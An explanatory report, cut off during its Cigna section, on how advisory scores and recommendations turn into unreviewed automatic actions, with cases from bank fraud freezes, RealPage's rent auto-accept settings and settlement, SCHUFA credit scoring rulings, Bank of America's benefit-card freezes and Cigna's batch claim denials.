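# How AI Recommendations Become Automatic Actions, and Where Human Checks Can Be Kept

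## How a recommendation turns into an action

Organisations use many AI systems to advise people. A bank's model scores payments for fraud, hiring software ranks applicants, a social network's filter flags posts, and software in a data centre recommends settings for the cooling plant. These outputs often take effect without anyone looking at them, although a person is supposed to review them and decide what to do. This happens because of a default setting, a link to another program, or a reviewer who has stopped reading.

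An advisory output is a score, ranking, flag or recommendation meant to inform a person. An action system is the software or machinery that carries out the resulting action, such as a payment ledger, a personnel database or a cooling controller. Whether a person really decides depends on what connects the two.

### One fraud alert, from data to frozen account

On a Saturday night, a hypothetical bank customer named Ines uses a phone she bought that afternoon to send £1,900 to someone she has never paid before.

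The bank's fraud software first collects data about the payment: the amount, the time, the new payee, the unfamiliar phone, and two years of past transactions. An employee could add missing information at this step, such as the fact that Ines called earlier to ask about registering a new phone. No bank could afford to have staff do this for every payment, so people mostly influence this step in advance, by choosing which data the software collects.

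A model then turns the data into a score, such as 83 on a scale from 0 to 99. The score estimates risk and changes nothing by itself. An analyst could consider it alongside the payment history before making a judgment.

A threshold rule comes next, triggering an action when a model's score reaches a set value. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes the fraud screening that Stripe, a payments company, provides to merchants. By default, a score of 65 or above counts as elevated risk and 75 or above as high risk. The software blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk payments through, though merchants on some plans can review the elevated-risk ones in a queue. When an error stops the evaluation and leaves no score, the payment still goes through in Stripe's sample record.

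Ines's bank freezes accounts at a threshold of 75. Somebody chose that number once for every customer, without examining any individual case. The bank could instead have the rule send Ines's case to an analyst, but the freeze would have to wait for the analyst's decision, because a human checkpoint is a point at which a person can examine an action and stop it before it takes effect. Under Stripe's "review" rules, a payment goes through before it joins the review queue, so the merchant's reviewer can refund it but cannot prevent it.

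At Ines's bank, the fraud software sends the ledger a request to freeze the account without waiting. Griffin's *Managing restrictions*, a guide from a UK bank, lists what such a request contains: the type of restriction, a reason code, a legal status and a note giving the context. Staff can also apply the same freeze by hand, according to Griffin's *You can now freeze and block bank accounts via the app*, and an employee who reads the case before pressing the button is the last person who can stop it. A program can fill in the compulsory note with the same sentence every time, so the note doesn't guarantee that anybody thought about the case. In Griffin's own example, a request sent from a command line produces a record that names a user as the person who applied the freeze. An auditor could not tell from that record alone whether she had read anything.

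The account then freezes. In Griffin's version, money can still come in but cannot go out. In other systems, a freeze does more. Treasury Prime's *locking an account*, a guide to US banking software, explains that a lock cancels pending transfers, suspends active cards and terminates any card the customer has not yet activated. Unlocking the account restores the suspended cards but not the terminated ones. A person who steps in at this stage can only repair the effects of the freeze, and some designs assign that repair to a person. Apiture's *Admin Customer Actions v0.2.0* lists a function with which software locks a customer out until an administrator at the bank restores access.

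In the last step, Ines finds out about the freeze when her app shows a message or her card fails in a shop. If the bank has automated every step, she is the first person to examine the freeze. She rings the bank, and the employee who answers may be the first member of staff to consider her case.

### APIs, and the difference between reading and writing

The message to the ledger travelled through an application programming interface, or API. The eCQI Resource Center's *Application programming interface (API)*, a page on a US government health site, defines the term as a set of rules that lets software applications communicate with each other. In practice, an API is a list of the requests a program accepts from other programs and the form each request must take. A program can send these requests without anyone opening a screen or pressing anything.

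Some requests only fetch information. For example, one request in Griffin's API lists the restrictions on an account without changing the account. A program that can only make requests like this has read access. A program that can apply a freeze has write access, meaning permission to change something in an action system. The "Read/Write API" in Open Banking's *API Specifications*, the UK standards for connecting outside firms to bank accounts, lets those firms fetch account information and start payments. TrueLayer's *Open Banking API Guide* explains that a firm with permission only to fetch information, such as the maker of a budgeting app, cannot start a payment.

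Banks and their suppliers tend to restrict write access. Griffin reserves freezes for users with a "Manage accounts" role, and Treasury Prime requires extra permissions because keeping people from their deposits can have regulatory consequences. A fraud model with only read access cannot freeze Ines's account, however high the score. This safeguard is more limited than it looks, because another program with write access may be acting on the model's scores.

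### Four functions, automated separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It describes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. An older scale, from work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, ranked whole systems on a single scale of ten levels. Ines's bank would be hard to place on that scale, but it is easy to describe by function. Software collects the data, a model analyses them, a threshold rule selects "freeze", and the ledger carries it out. If an analyst replaced the threshold rule, the other three functions would remain as automatic as before.

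The phrase "decision support" covers only the first three functions. In a discussion of military uses, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes support systems that parse raw intelligence, build a picture of the situation, and generate and rank courses of action for commanders. The description does not include carrying out the decision. Selection is only partly automatic, because a ranked list still leaves commanders a choice. They have less of a choice when the system offers a single recommendation with an "accept" button.

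A buyer can't tell from the label "decision support" what happens after a model makes a recommendation. A bank can buy a fraud model under that label, connect its output to the ledger, and go on calling it decision support, and the vendor's brochure would still describe the model accurately.

### Three ways to lose the reviewer

Suppose that Ines's bank began with an analyst approving every freeze. There are three ways in which her review can disappear.

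An auto-accept setting lets recommendations within set limits take effect without anyone approving them. For example, a manager might turn it on for scores above 90 during a wave of fraud and leave it on afterward. A vendor can also control the limit instead of the customer. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* describes an option that permanently replaces the default rule for the highest-risk payments and manages the blocking threshold automatically. The merchant chooses a business goal, such as "Maximize revenue", rather than a numerical threshold.

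Another system can act on the output before the analyst does, or without her. The bank's payments team, which had no part in buying the fraud tool, finds the scores in a shared database and writes a program that declines transfers above 80. The analyst still works carefully through her queue, but the transfers in it have already failed. A test of the fraud tool would not reveal this, because nobody has changed the tool. Drawing on their assessment of an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue more generally in *Transparency as Answerability* that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a whole process and not about an algorithm. The same ranking might put applicants in order on a recruiter's screen, or feed a filter that hides everyone below fiftieth place.

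The analyst may also stay in the process but stop examining the alerts. Her screen opens with "freeze" already selected, she has 200 alerts to clear, and almost every alert she has looked into justified the freeze. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect an automated one. It cites Wagner's 2019 term for this, "quasi-automation". One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody but frequently followed the tool. This suggests quasi-automation but doesn't establish it, since officers who checked every case conscientiously would also agree with a decent tool most of the time.

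Researchers have names for these two habits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this fatigue among people who supervise AI agents and stresses that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

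Anyone who wants to restore the review has to know which of these things happened. An auditor can find an auto-accept setting in the software's configuration. Finding a program that reads another team's scores requires tracing every use of the output, perhaps across several companies. If an analyst has stopped reading the recommendations, the log of approvals may look just like that of an analyst who reads them all. Partly for this reason, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, under which the organisation should treat a system as if it were operating on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

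### A working test for real review

A reviewer needs information, competence, time, and the authority to change the outcome. Take away any one of them and the review is nominal. (Lawyers work with a close relative of this test under the name of meaningful human involvement.)

For the analyst at Ines's bank, information means the payment history and the call about the new phone, as well as the score of 83. She should read the score with some care, because Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform. Competence means that she knows what ordinary spending looks like and where the model tends to go wrong. She has time if she can spend several minutes on a doubtful case that needs them. She has authority if she can release the payment before the freeze takes effect, without fearing for her next appraisal.

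Poland's public employment service failed on all four counts. According to the EDPS, between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the formal power to override the category, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The failure in the Basque Country was narrower. Judges there received scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They had ample formal authority, but judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores.

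The research behind the test divides the conditions slightly differently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is roughly authority. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation and the possible interventions, so it covers information and competence. Time affects both epistemic access and self-control, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. The working test leaves out fitting intentions, the willingness to make the effort. This is a gap, because an analyst whose bonus depends on clearing the queue can have all the information, competence, time and authority she needs and still approve every case without checking it. But an outsider can apply the working test by counting the minutes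 per case, looking at the screen and reading the rules on overrides, while intentions are much harder to inspect.

### Deliberate automation and drift

Freezing an account automatically is sometimes justified. If a thief has Ines's phone, the money can be gone in minutes, and an analyst who starts work on Monday would be too late to help her. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) favours keeping people mentally engaged in decisions, but accepts that high automation can be beneficial where stakes are low or time is short.

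Adding a person does not reliably improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is today, but it is evidence against assuming that adding a human reviewer is always an improvement.

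Holmberg and colleagues object to accidental automation, where designers set out to support a human decision and too often end up automating it. The problem is that the system's role changes without anyone deciding on, declaring or testing the change. The missing test is easy to underrate because the model has not changed, but *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) explains why the old test results do not carry over. A prediction in use is an intervention, since it affects decisions and through them outcomes, so its effects need to be measured in the specific setting where it operates.

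Suppose Ines's bank handles 100,000 payments a day, 500 of them score 75 or above, and 100 of those 500 are fraud. While the scores go to analysts, each of the 400 false alarms takes an analyst four minutes. That adds up to about 27 hours of staff time a day, which is a nuisance the bank can afford. Once the scores trigger freezes, the model is just as accurate as before, but the same false alarms leave 400 customers a day unable to pay their rent or buy petrol.

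A bank that made this change on purpose would probably raise the threshold, and would have other questions to settle first. Treasury Prime advises its clients to write a plan before they lock any account, covering what triggers a lock, how long it may last (Treasury Prime suggests at most five business days), how staff will get the customer's side, and what message the customer will see. The payments team that found the scores in a shared database thought it was only adding a filter, so it wrote no such plan.

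## Accept-by-default settings: rental pricing software

The payments team at Ines's bank automated a decision without noticing, but the federal government alleges that a software vendor in the US rental market deliberately moved its customers from treating its recommendations as advice to accepting them automatically.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the landlords of apartment buildings. By its own estimate, it controls at least 80% of the US market for such products. The federal government and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The amended complaint appears in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register. The plaintiffs mainly accuse RealPage of using confidential data from competing landlords to recommend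 rents to each of them. Paragraphs 61 to 74 cover how RealPage got landlords to follow the recommendations.

These are all allegations. RealPage has consistently denied breaking any law, as the real estate news outlet RISMedia reported, and it settled before a trial could test the claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which internal documents to quote. Still, much of the passage consists of details such as default settings and lines in a training guide, which are fairly easy to check.

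### The morning review

RealPage's YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, recommended a rent each day for every floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in a building. Every morning the landlord's property manager chose whether to accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent, or override it with another figure. The options were the same for new leases and renewals.

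Accepting recommendations took less work than rejecting them. A manager could accept them all at once, but she had to reject them one at a time and write "specific business commentary" for each. Keeping yesterday's rent counted as a rejection, so it also required an explanation. RealPage required her to cite something the model could not account for, such as construction nearby or renovations in the building, and not just a preference for another price.

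Suppose a manager looks after twelve floor plans and thinks the recommended rent is too high for all of them. She can accept all twelve recommendations with one action, but rejecting them takes twelve written explanations. At three minutes each, that is 36 minutes of writing, and RealPage asked for the review to be finished by 9:30 a.m. She will probably object only to the worst recommendations and accept smaller differences, such as a rent of $2,020 where she would have charged $2,000.

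It is reasonable to make managers explain an override, because writing down a reason forces some thought and the vendor can use the reasons to find its model's errors. The same argument applies to acceptances, since a manager can approve twelve rents with one click without looking at any of them. A vendor that wanted careful judgment could also ask for a reason on a random sample of acceptances.

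### Taking the disagreement to the boss

When a property manager rejected a recommended price, the rejection and its written reason went to a pricing advisor employed by RealPage or, at some landlords, to an in-house revenue manager certified by RealPage. The advisor accepted the agreed prices within an hour. When the advisor disagreed with a rejection, for example because the software recommended an increase and the property manager wanted a cut, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the property manager's superior.

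RealPage described the advisors as part of a system of "checks and balances". One client valued the arrangement because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion, which is a benefit if managers tend to panic and cut rents after a slow week. But the system only checked managers who rejected a recommendation. A manager who accepted a bad one had no dispute with the advisor, so the decision never went to her boss.

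Under the working test for real review, the property manager had formal authority to override the software but could expect a conversation with her superior if she did. The vendor supplied this discouragement as part of its product, whereas in Poland's employment service some local managers discouraged overrides on their own initiative.

Landlords who bought the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to match. A property manager who wanted to lower rents to fill empty apartments was therefore arguing against her employer's official measure of success. One client complained to RealPage about the overall design, saying it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" take the recommendations.

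### Auto-accept and its limits

YieldStar and AI Revenue Management both had an auto-accept setting. Its default limits were a 3% change in a day and an 8% change in a week. Landlords could change the limits or turn the setting off.

They could also turn on partial auto-accept. When a recommendation exceeded a limit, this setting applied the change up to the limit. In the Department of Justice's example, the software recommends a 5% increase when the daily limit is 4%, and partial auto-accept raises the rent by 4%. A limit can be used to hold an unusually large change until a person reviews it, but partial auto-accept lets the change go ahead at the maximum permitted size.

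Suppose an apartment has an asking rent of $2,000, partial auto-accept is on with default limits, and the model keeps recommending large increases. The rent rises 3% to $2,060 on the first day and another 3% to $2,121.80 on the second. A third 3% increase would exceed the weekly limit, so the rent stops at $2,160 for the rest of the week. If the software measures each week's limit from the rent at the start of that week, the rent can reach $2,332.80 after two weeks, about $2,519 after three and about $2,721 after four, a 36% increase that no one has clicked to accept.

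These figures are maximums, not observed increases. The model would have to recommend increases that large week after week, and a landlord who charged $2,721 for a $2,000 apartment would soon have trouble finding tenants. RealPage's software also had a separate "governor" that limited how much a recommendation could differ from the previous day's. The asking rent applies only to new leases and renewals, so rent would not rise for a tenant in the middle of a lease.

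A daily limit gives little protection against a persistent error. Suppose the model wrongly calculates that the $2,000 apartment should rent for $2,200 and keeps producing that figure. No single step exceeds 3%, yet the rent reaches $2,200 early in the second week. The limits delay the full increase by about a week, which helps only if someone checks the rent during that week.

The limits applied to both increases and decreases, so in principle the same rent could fall to $1,840 in one week and to about $1,433 in four. However, the plaintiffs also alleged that RealPage's software would not recommend rents below a floor derived from competitors' data, but could recommend rents above the corresponding ceiling. If so, automatic acceptance could raise rents further than it could lower them.

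### Switched on at zero

RealPage's internal guidance for setting up new customers said that auto-accept "should be confirmed as 'on'", with limits in place. The company allegedly trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who did not want the feature turn it on with limits of 0%. At that setting, auto-accept never accepts a price change, so the property manager still reviews every recommendation.

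The Department of Justice says the purpose is that once the feature is on, the advisor only has to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. A landlord's executives might want to discuss whether software should set rents without review, but raising a limit from 0% to 1%, or from 3% to 4%, sounds like a routine adjustment that someone more junior may well decide. An auditor who only checked whether auto-accept was on would miss the change, because it would be on both before and after.

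According to its training material, RealPage aimed to build enough trust that clients would let auto-accept run with "very wide parameters", which the material equated with accepting all recommendations. RealPage trained advisors to hold an "accountability conversation" with clients who were reluctant to widen their limits, and suggested asking whether a client who was not ready for auto-accept was ready for revenue management at all.

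Firms have other reasons to drop a review, such as saving staff time, and some of these landlords may not have needed persuading to do so. The complaint doesn't give the number of landlords who turned on auto-accept or how wide a range they set for it. It mentions only "a significant number" who handed over pricing through auto-accept or other settings. The training material is therefore good evidence of what RealPage wanted its customers to do, but weaker evidence of what they did.

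### What counts as accepting a recommendation

The acceptance rate is the best evidence of how customers behave, but it depends heavily on how acceptance is defined. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted when the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of the recommended rent. By that definition, landlords nationwide accepted an average of 40% to 50% of new-lease recommendations from January 2017 to June 2023. The Department of Justice also gives figures for two wider bands. The last column of the table below gives the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change) implied by each definition.

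| Final rent is within | Range for a $2,000 recommendation | Share accepted | Implied override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% | 50–60% |
| 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | nearly 60% | a little over 40% |
| 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | more than 85% | under 15% |

Landlords' lawyers could cite the first row as evidence that people were still making the decisions, and tenants' lawyers could cite the last row as evidence that people had stopped making them.

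The government reasonably argues that the 1% definition understates the software's influence. A manager who planned to charge $1,900, saw a recommendation of $2,000 and settled on $1,960 has responded to the recommendation, but counts as having rejected it under RealPage's definition. One RealPage employee thought the gap between the recommended and final rents was a better measure than a count of acceptances. The software also adjusted the rents of individual apartments after the manager had accepted or rejected the recommendation for the floor plan, so it set part of the final price even after a rejection.

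The wider definitions have the opposite fault, because a final rent can be close to the recommendation without being influenced by it. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,030, a manager who leaves the rent alone without looking at the recommendation still ends up within 2.5% of it. Rents seldom change much in a day, so many recommendations may already have been within 5% of the existing rent. Interpreting the 85% figure requires knowing how often that happened, which the government doesn't report. The 1% figure also fits poorly with the government's argument. Final rents differed from the recommendation by more than 1% at least half the time, which suggests that managers didn't approve every recommendation they were shown.

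Partial auto-accept can also count as a rejection, even though no person was involved. If the software recommends $2,200 for the $2,000 apartment and the 3% limit stops the increase at $2,060, the final rent is more than 6% below the recommendation, which is a rejection under all three definitions.

An average also hides differences between landlords. One might let auto-accept run with very wide limits while another disputes the software's recommendations every morning, and an average of 45% would describe neither. Anyone trying to find out whether people still decide should first separate the rents a setting accepted from those a person decided, then check whether managers in the second group overrode the software more often when it was wrong. The override rate alone doesn't show this, because a high rate may reflect arbitrary overrides and a low one may reflect good recommendations.

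### The settlement and the judgment

RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage paid no financial penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the government settled to avoid the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial.

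A settlement of this kind becomes a final judgment only after a court approves it. The government still supported its proposal after receiving eight public comments, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2026). Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement.

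The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), in the version submitted to the court in November, allows RealPage to keep offering auto-accept only if each user must set the limits individually, including the largest permitted increase or decrease. Landlords therefore have to choose these numbers themselves and can no longer rely on the old defaults of 3% and 8%.

Other clauses deal with the unequal effort of accepting and rejecting recommendations. RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede the rejection of a recommendation "in any way". It may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or reward its own staff for getting landlords to accept them. Software that required a written explanation for every rejection would be hard to defend under these terms. Landlords may still record in the software why their managers rejected a recommendation, so a landlord that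 wants written reasons can keep asking for them.

The judgment also treats a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive information, which RealPage may not pass to other landlords. According to the complaint, in January 2018 a director at Willow Bridge, a property management company, asked a counterpart at its competitor Greystar how Greystar used auto-accept. The counterpart replied with Greystar's standard daily and weekly limits and the days of the week on which the feature ran. Greystar is subject to a separate judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March. It bars Greystar from sharing such information with other landlords when setting rents, and from using commercial pricing software that requires or pays it to accept recommendations.

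A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can extend that by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government may end it after four. How much the judgment changed in practice is uncertain, since RealPage told RISMedia that it had already made or planned the changes.

A group of states has told the court that the federal settlement does not resolve their own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Strupp (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that a federal court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate class action by renters. The defendants who settled also deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

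The federal judgment addresses a competition problem. If rival landlords all keep the same vendor's defaults, their rents may move together, so the judgment makes each landlord choose its own limits. It does much less to ensure that anyone reviews the rents. The terms set no maximum for the limits and do not require a person to look at the prices that auto-accept has approved. A landlord could set a limit of 50% a day and never open the software again, and it would still satisfy the auto-accept clause, which requires only that the landlord choose the limits independently.

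## Scores that trigger refusals and freezes: credit, fraud and insurance claims

When a lender, bank or health insurer acts on an output that nobody has reviewed, a customer may be refused a loan, lose the use of an account or have a medical claim denied. If the output was wrong, she usually has to get the decision reversed herself, whereas a landlord whose software sets the wrong rent can change it the next morning.

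The software that triggers a refusal or freeze need not be sophisticated. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates its scores with a statistical model. As far as regulators and reporters have described them, Bank of America's fraud filter for unemployment benefits and the claims system of the US health insurer Cigna both used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

### SCHUFA: one firm scores and another refuses

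SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It supplies other firms with a score that estimates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments such as loan repayments. To calculate the score, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

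A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

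OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself a decision. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is such a decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that the calculation was plainly automated. It found the effect on the loan applicant, OQ, significant because the Wiesbaden court had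 established that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a score is too low.

The judges worried that treating the score as mere preparation, and only the bank's refusal as a decision, would leave a gap in protection. OQ has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have to give her that information, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to, but it generally could not, since SCHUFA keeps the weights to itself. Two firms could then avoid the rules by dividing the work between them.

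The same division makes a proper review difficult even when both firms want one. A loan officer who can decide the loan but sees only the score cannot tell whether a mistaken entry lowered it. An employee at SCHUFA could see and correct the entry but cannot change the loan decision. Neither meets the working test for real review, which requires both information and authority.

"Draws strongly" is a vague standard, and the court gave no numerical threshold. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off, it almost certainly draws strongly on the score. If a second lender refuses 600 of 1,000 similar applicants and lends to the other 400 after looking at their payslips, the case is much harder to classify. The same score could therefore be an automated decision at one lender and not at the other, and SCHUFA could not tell which from its own records. Even the 980 refusals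 leave some doubt, because staff who read every file might have turned down most of those applicants anyway.

### Proving that the score decided

The ruling left rejected applicants to prove how the bank had made its decision, and German courts disagreed about how much proof they needed. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred the score's decisive role from its commercial use and from letters sent by banks, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In April the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a firm that pays for the scores relied on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). That presumption is generous to applicants, since a lender can pay for a score and still give it little weight.

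The appeal court in Munich took the opposite view. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) requires a claimant who wants to stop the scoring to show specifically that a firm's decision in her own case rested solely or decisively on the score. She cannot see the firm's files, which contain the evidence she would need.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a rule between these two. If SCHUFA sends a firm a score and the firm refuses a contract shortly afterwards, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the rulings, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reported that the judges named six appeal courts that had required too much of consumers. The presumption will sometimes be wrong,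 because a bank can receive a score and refuse the loan on the same day because of the applicant's income. But it moves the burden of proof to SCHUFA, which can ask its customers how they use the scores.

The four people who brought the cases did not win outright. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, SCHUFA had already given them their stored data, the scores it had sent out over the previous twelve months, and tables of the types of data used with the default risk attached to each. They wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose much more, but the federal court partly overturned its judgments and sent the cases back. A person can now demand the fuller explanation only after a score has noticeably affected a contract. Rijo reported that SCHUFA must then explain how it weighs each type of data and may not refuse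 simply by citing trade secrecy.

Hubrig objects that this reduces a right of access to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The objection has some force, because an error is easiest to fix before a bank has acted on it. Still, people can get their stored data and look for wrong entries before they are refused, although they cannot find out before then how much each entry matters.

OQ did better in her own dispute. The Wiesbaden court rejected the commissioner's view that SCHUFA had told her enough, according to PPC Land.

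The CJEU's ruling also raised doubts about whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. Such automated decisions are prohibited unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The only German law that might have qualified was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did, partly because the section regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

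Germany's legislators responded with a new section 37a, which took effect on 20 November 2026. In February, Bitkom (2026), a trade association for the digital industry, welcomed the aim of legal certainty but argued that the draft did not achieve it. It particularly objected to a blanket ban on using address data. The old section allowed firms to use a person's address if they told the person beforehand and did not rely on address data alone.

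In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method with twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. The method may help people understand their scores, but banks can still use those scores to refuse loans automatically.

### Bank of America: freezing the accounts of people who reported theft

Bank of America controlled both the flag and the account, so it had the information and authority it needed for a proper review. It carried out such reviews until September 2020, then stopped because there were too many cases.

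The bank had contracts with twelve US states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. When a cardholder reported a payment she had not authorised, US law required the bank to investigate. Until late September 2020, staff could compare the transaction's location with her home and habits, check cash machine footage, and contact her. This account comes from the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

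Reports of unauthorised payments surged in the summer of 2020, as the pandemic put millions out of work. On 28 September the bank began running every report through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report matched any one of them, the bank concluded that no unauthorised payment had occurred, rejected the claim and froze the account. The CFPB called the filter "a simple set of flags" with a low bar for freezing accounts.

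A rule that needs only one match out of three can catch many honest people even when each indicator is fairly accurate. If each indicator wrongly matched 5% of honest reports, and the errors were independent, the filter would reject about 14% of them. (These percentages are hypothetical.)

The process began when a customer called the bank for help. Suppose a thief took $500 from a card that held $2,000. If the cardholder called to recover the money and her report matched an indicator, she lost access to the remaining $1,500 as well. The bank also refused new benefit payments into frozen accounts.

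In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take "a detailed review of specific accounts", which was "unmanageable" given the volume. From then until 8 June 2021, it still used the filter to reject about 188,000 reports from people whose claims it should not have rejected on that basis. The order does not give the number of fraudulent reports that the filter caught, so the filter's error rate is unknown.

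The need for speed, which can justify an automatic freeze, is a weak defence here because the bank froze some accounts about ten weeks after the filter flagged them. From 4 October to 2 December 2020, it mistakenly failed to freeze flagged accounts. When it discovered the mistake, it froze them around 17 December, except where the customer had asked for reconsideration or the bank had already changed its mind. By then, a fraudster would have had plenty of time to withdraw the money, and the bank would have had time to look at some of the accounts.

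The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 reports from California that it had already investigated and paid between April and September 2020. It decided that no error had occurred in these cases and took the money back. In doing so, it used a rule with three indicators to overturn conclusions that staff had reached with more evidence. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only when a cardholder asked it to.

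Customers in California found it especially hard to get a freeze lifted. The bank generally sent them to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) to verify their identity again. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank was in constant contact with the department that summer but introduced the filter without telling it.

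Many customers did not know what they had to fix, because the bank's rejection letters failed to mention the freeze and some of its call-centre agents wrongly said the state had ordered it. As with SCHUFA and the lenders, each organisation could send the customer to the other. Until March 2021 a person at the bank could review the freeze and make an exception only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

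Customers went weeks and sometimes months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks. A block still stopped every transaction, but customers could unblock the card by verifying their identity with the bank itself. This was a considerable improvement, and it did not require the detailed review that the bank had called unmanageable. The filter kept rejecting the underlying claims until June.

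In July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million, JD Supra reported. The bank also had to compensate customers. A spokesperson pointed to the responsibilities of the states that had hired the bank, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing*.

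The CFPB order prohibits the bank from rejecting a report or freezing one of these accounts "solely" because of an automated filter. The bank could satisfy that rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every flag, so the order also requires it to reasonably consider all relevant information, including its own records, when it investigates a report.

### Cigna: signing denials in batches

Cigna's claims system is an example of human review reduced to clicking "confirm". Many US states require a doctor at the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the US investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing such rejections without opening the patients' files.

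The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compares each claim it handles with the list and flags any treatment that does not match the diagnosis. The flagged claims go to Cigna's medical directors, doctors employed to review claims, who sign the denials in batches. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, said these claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He had earlier helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

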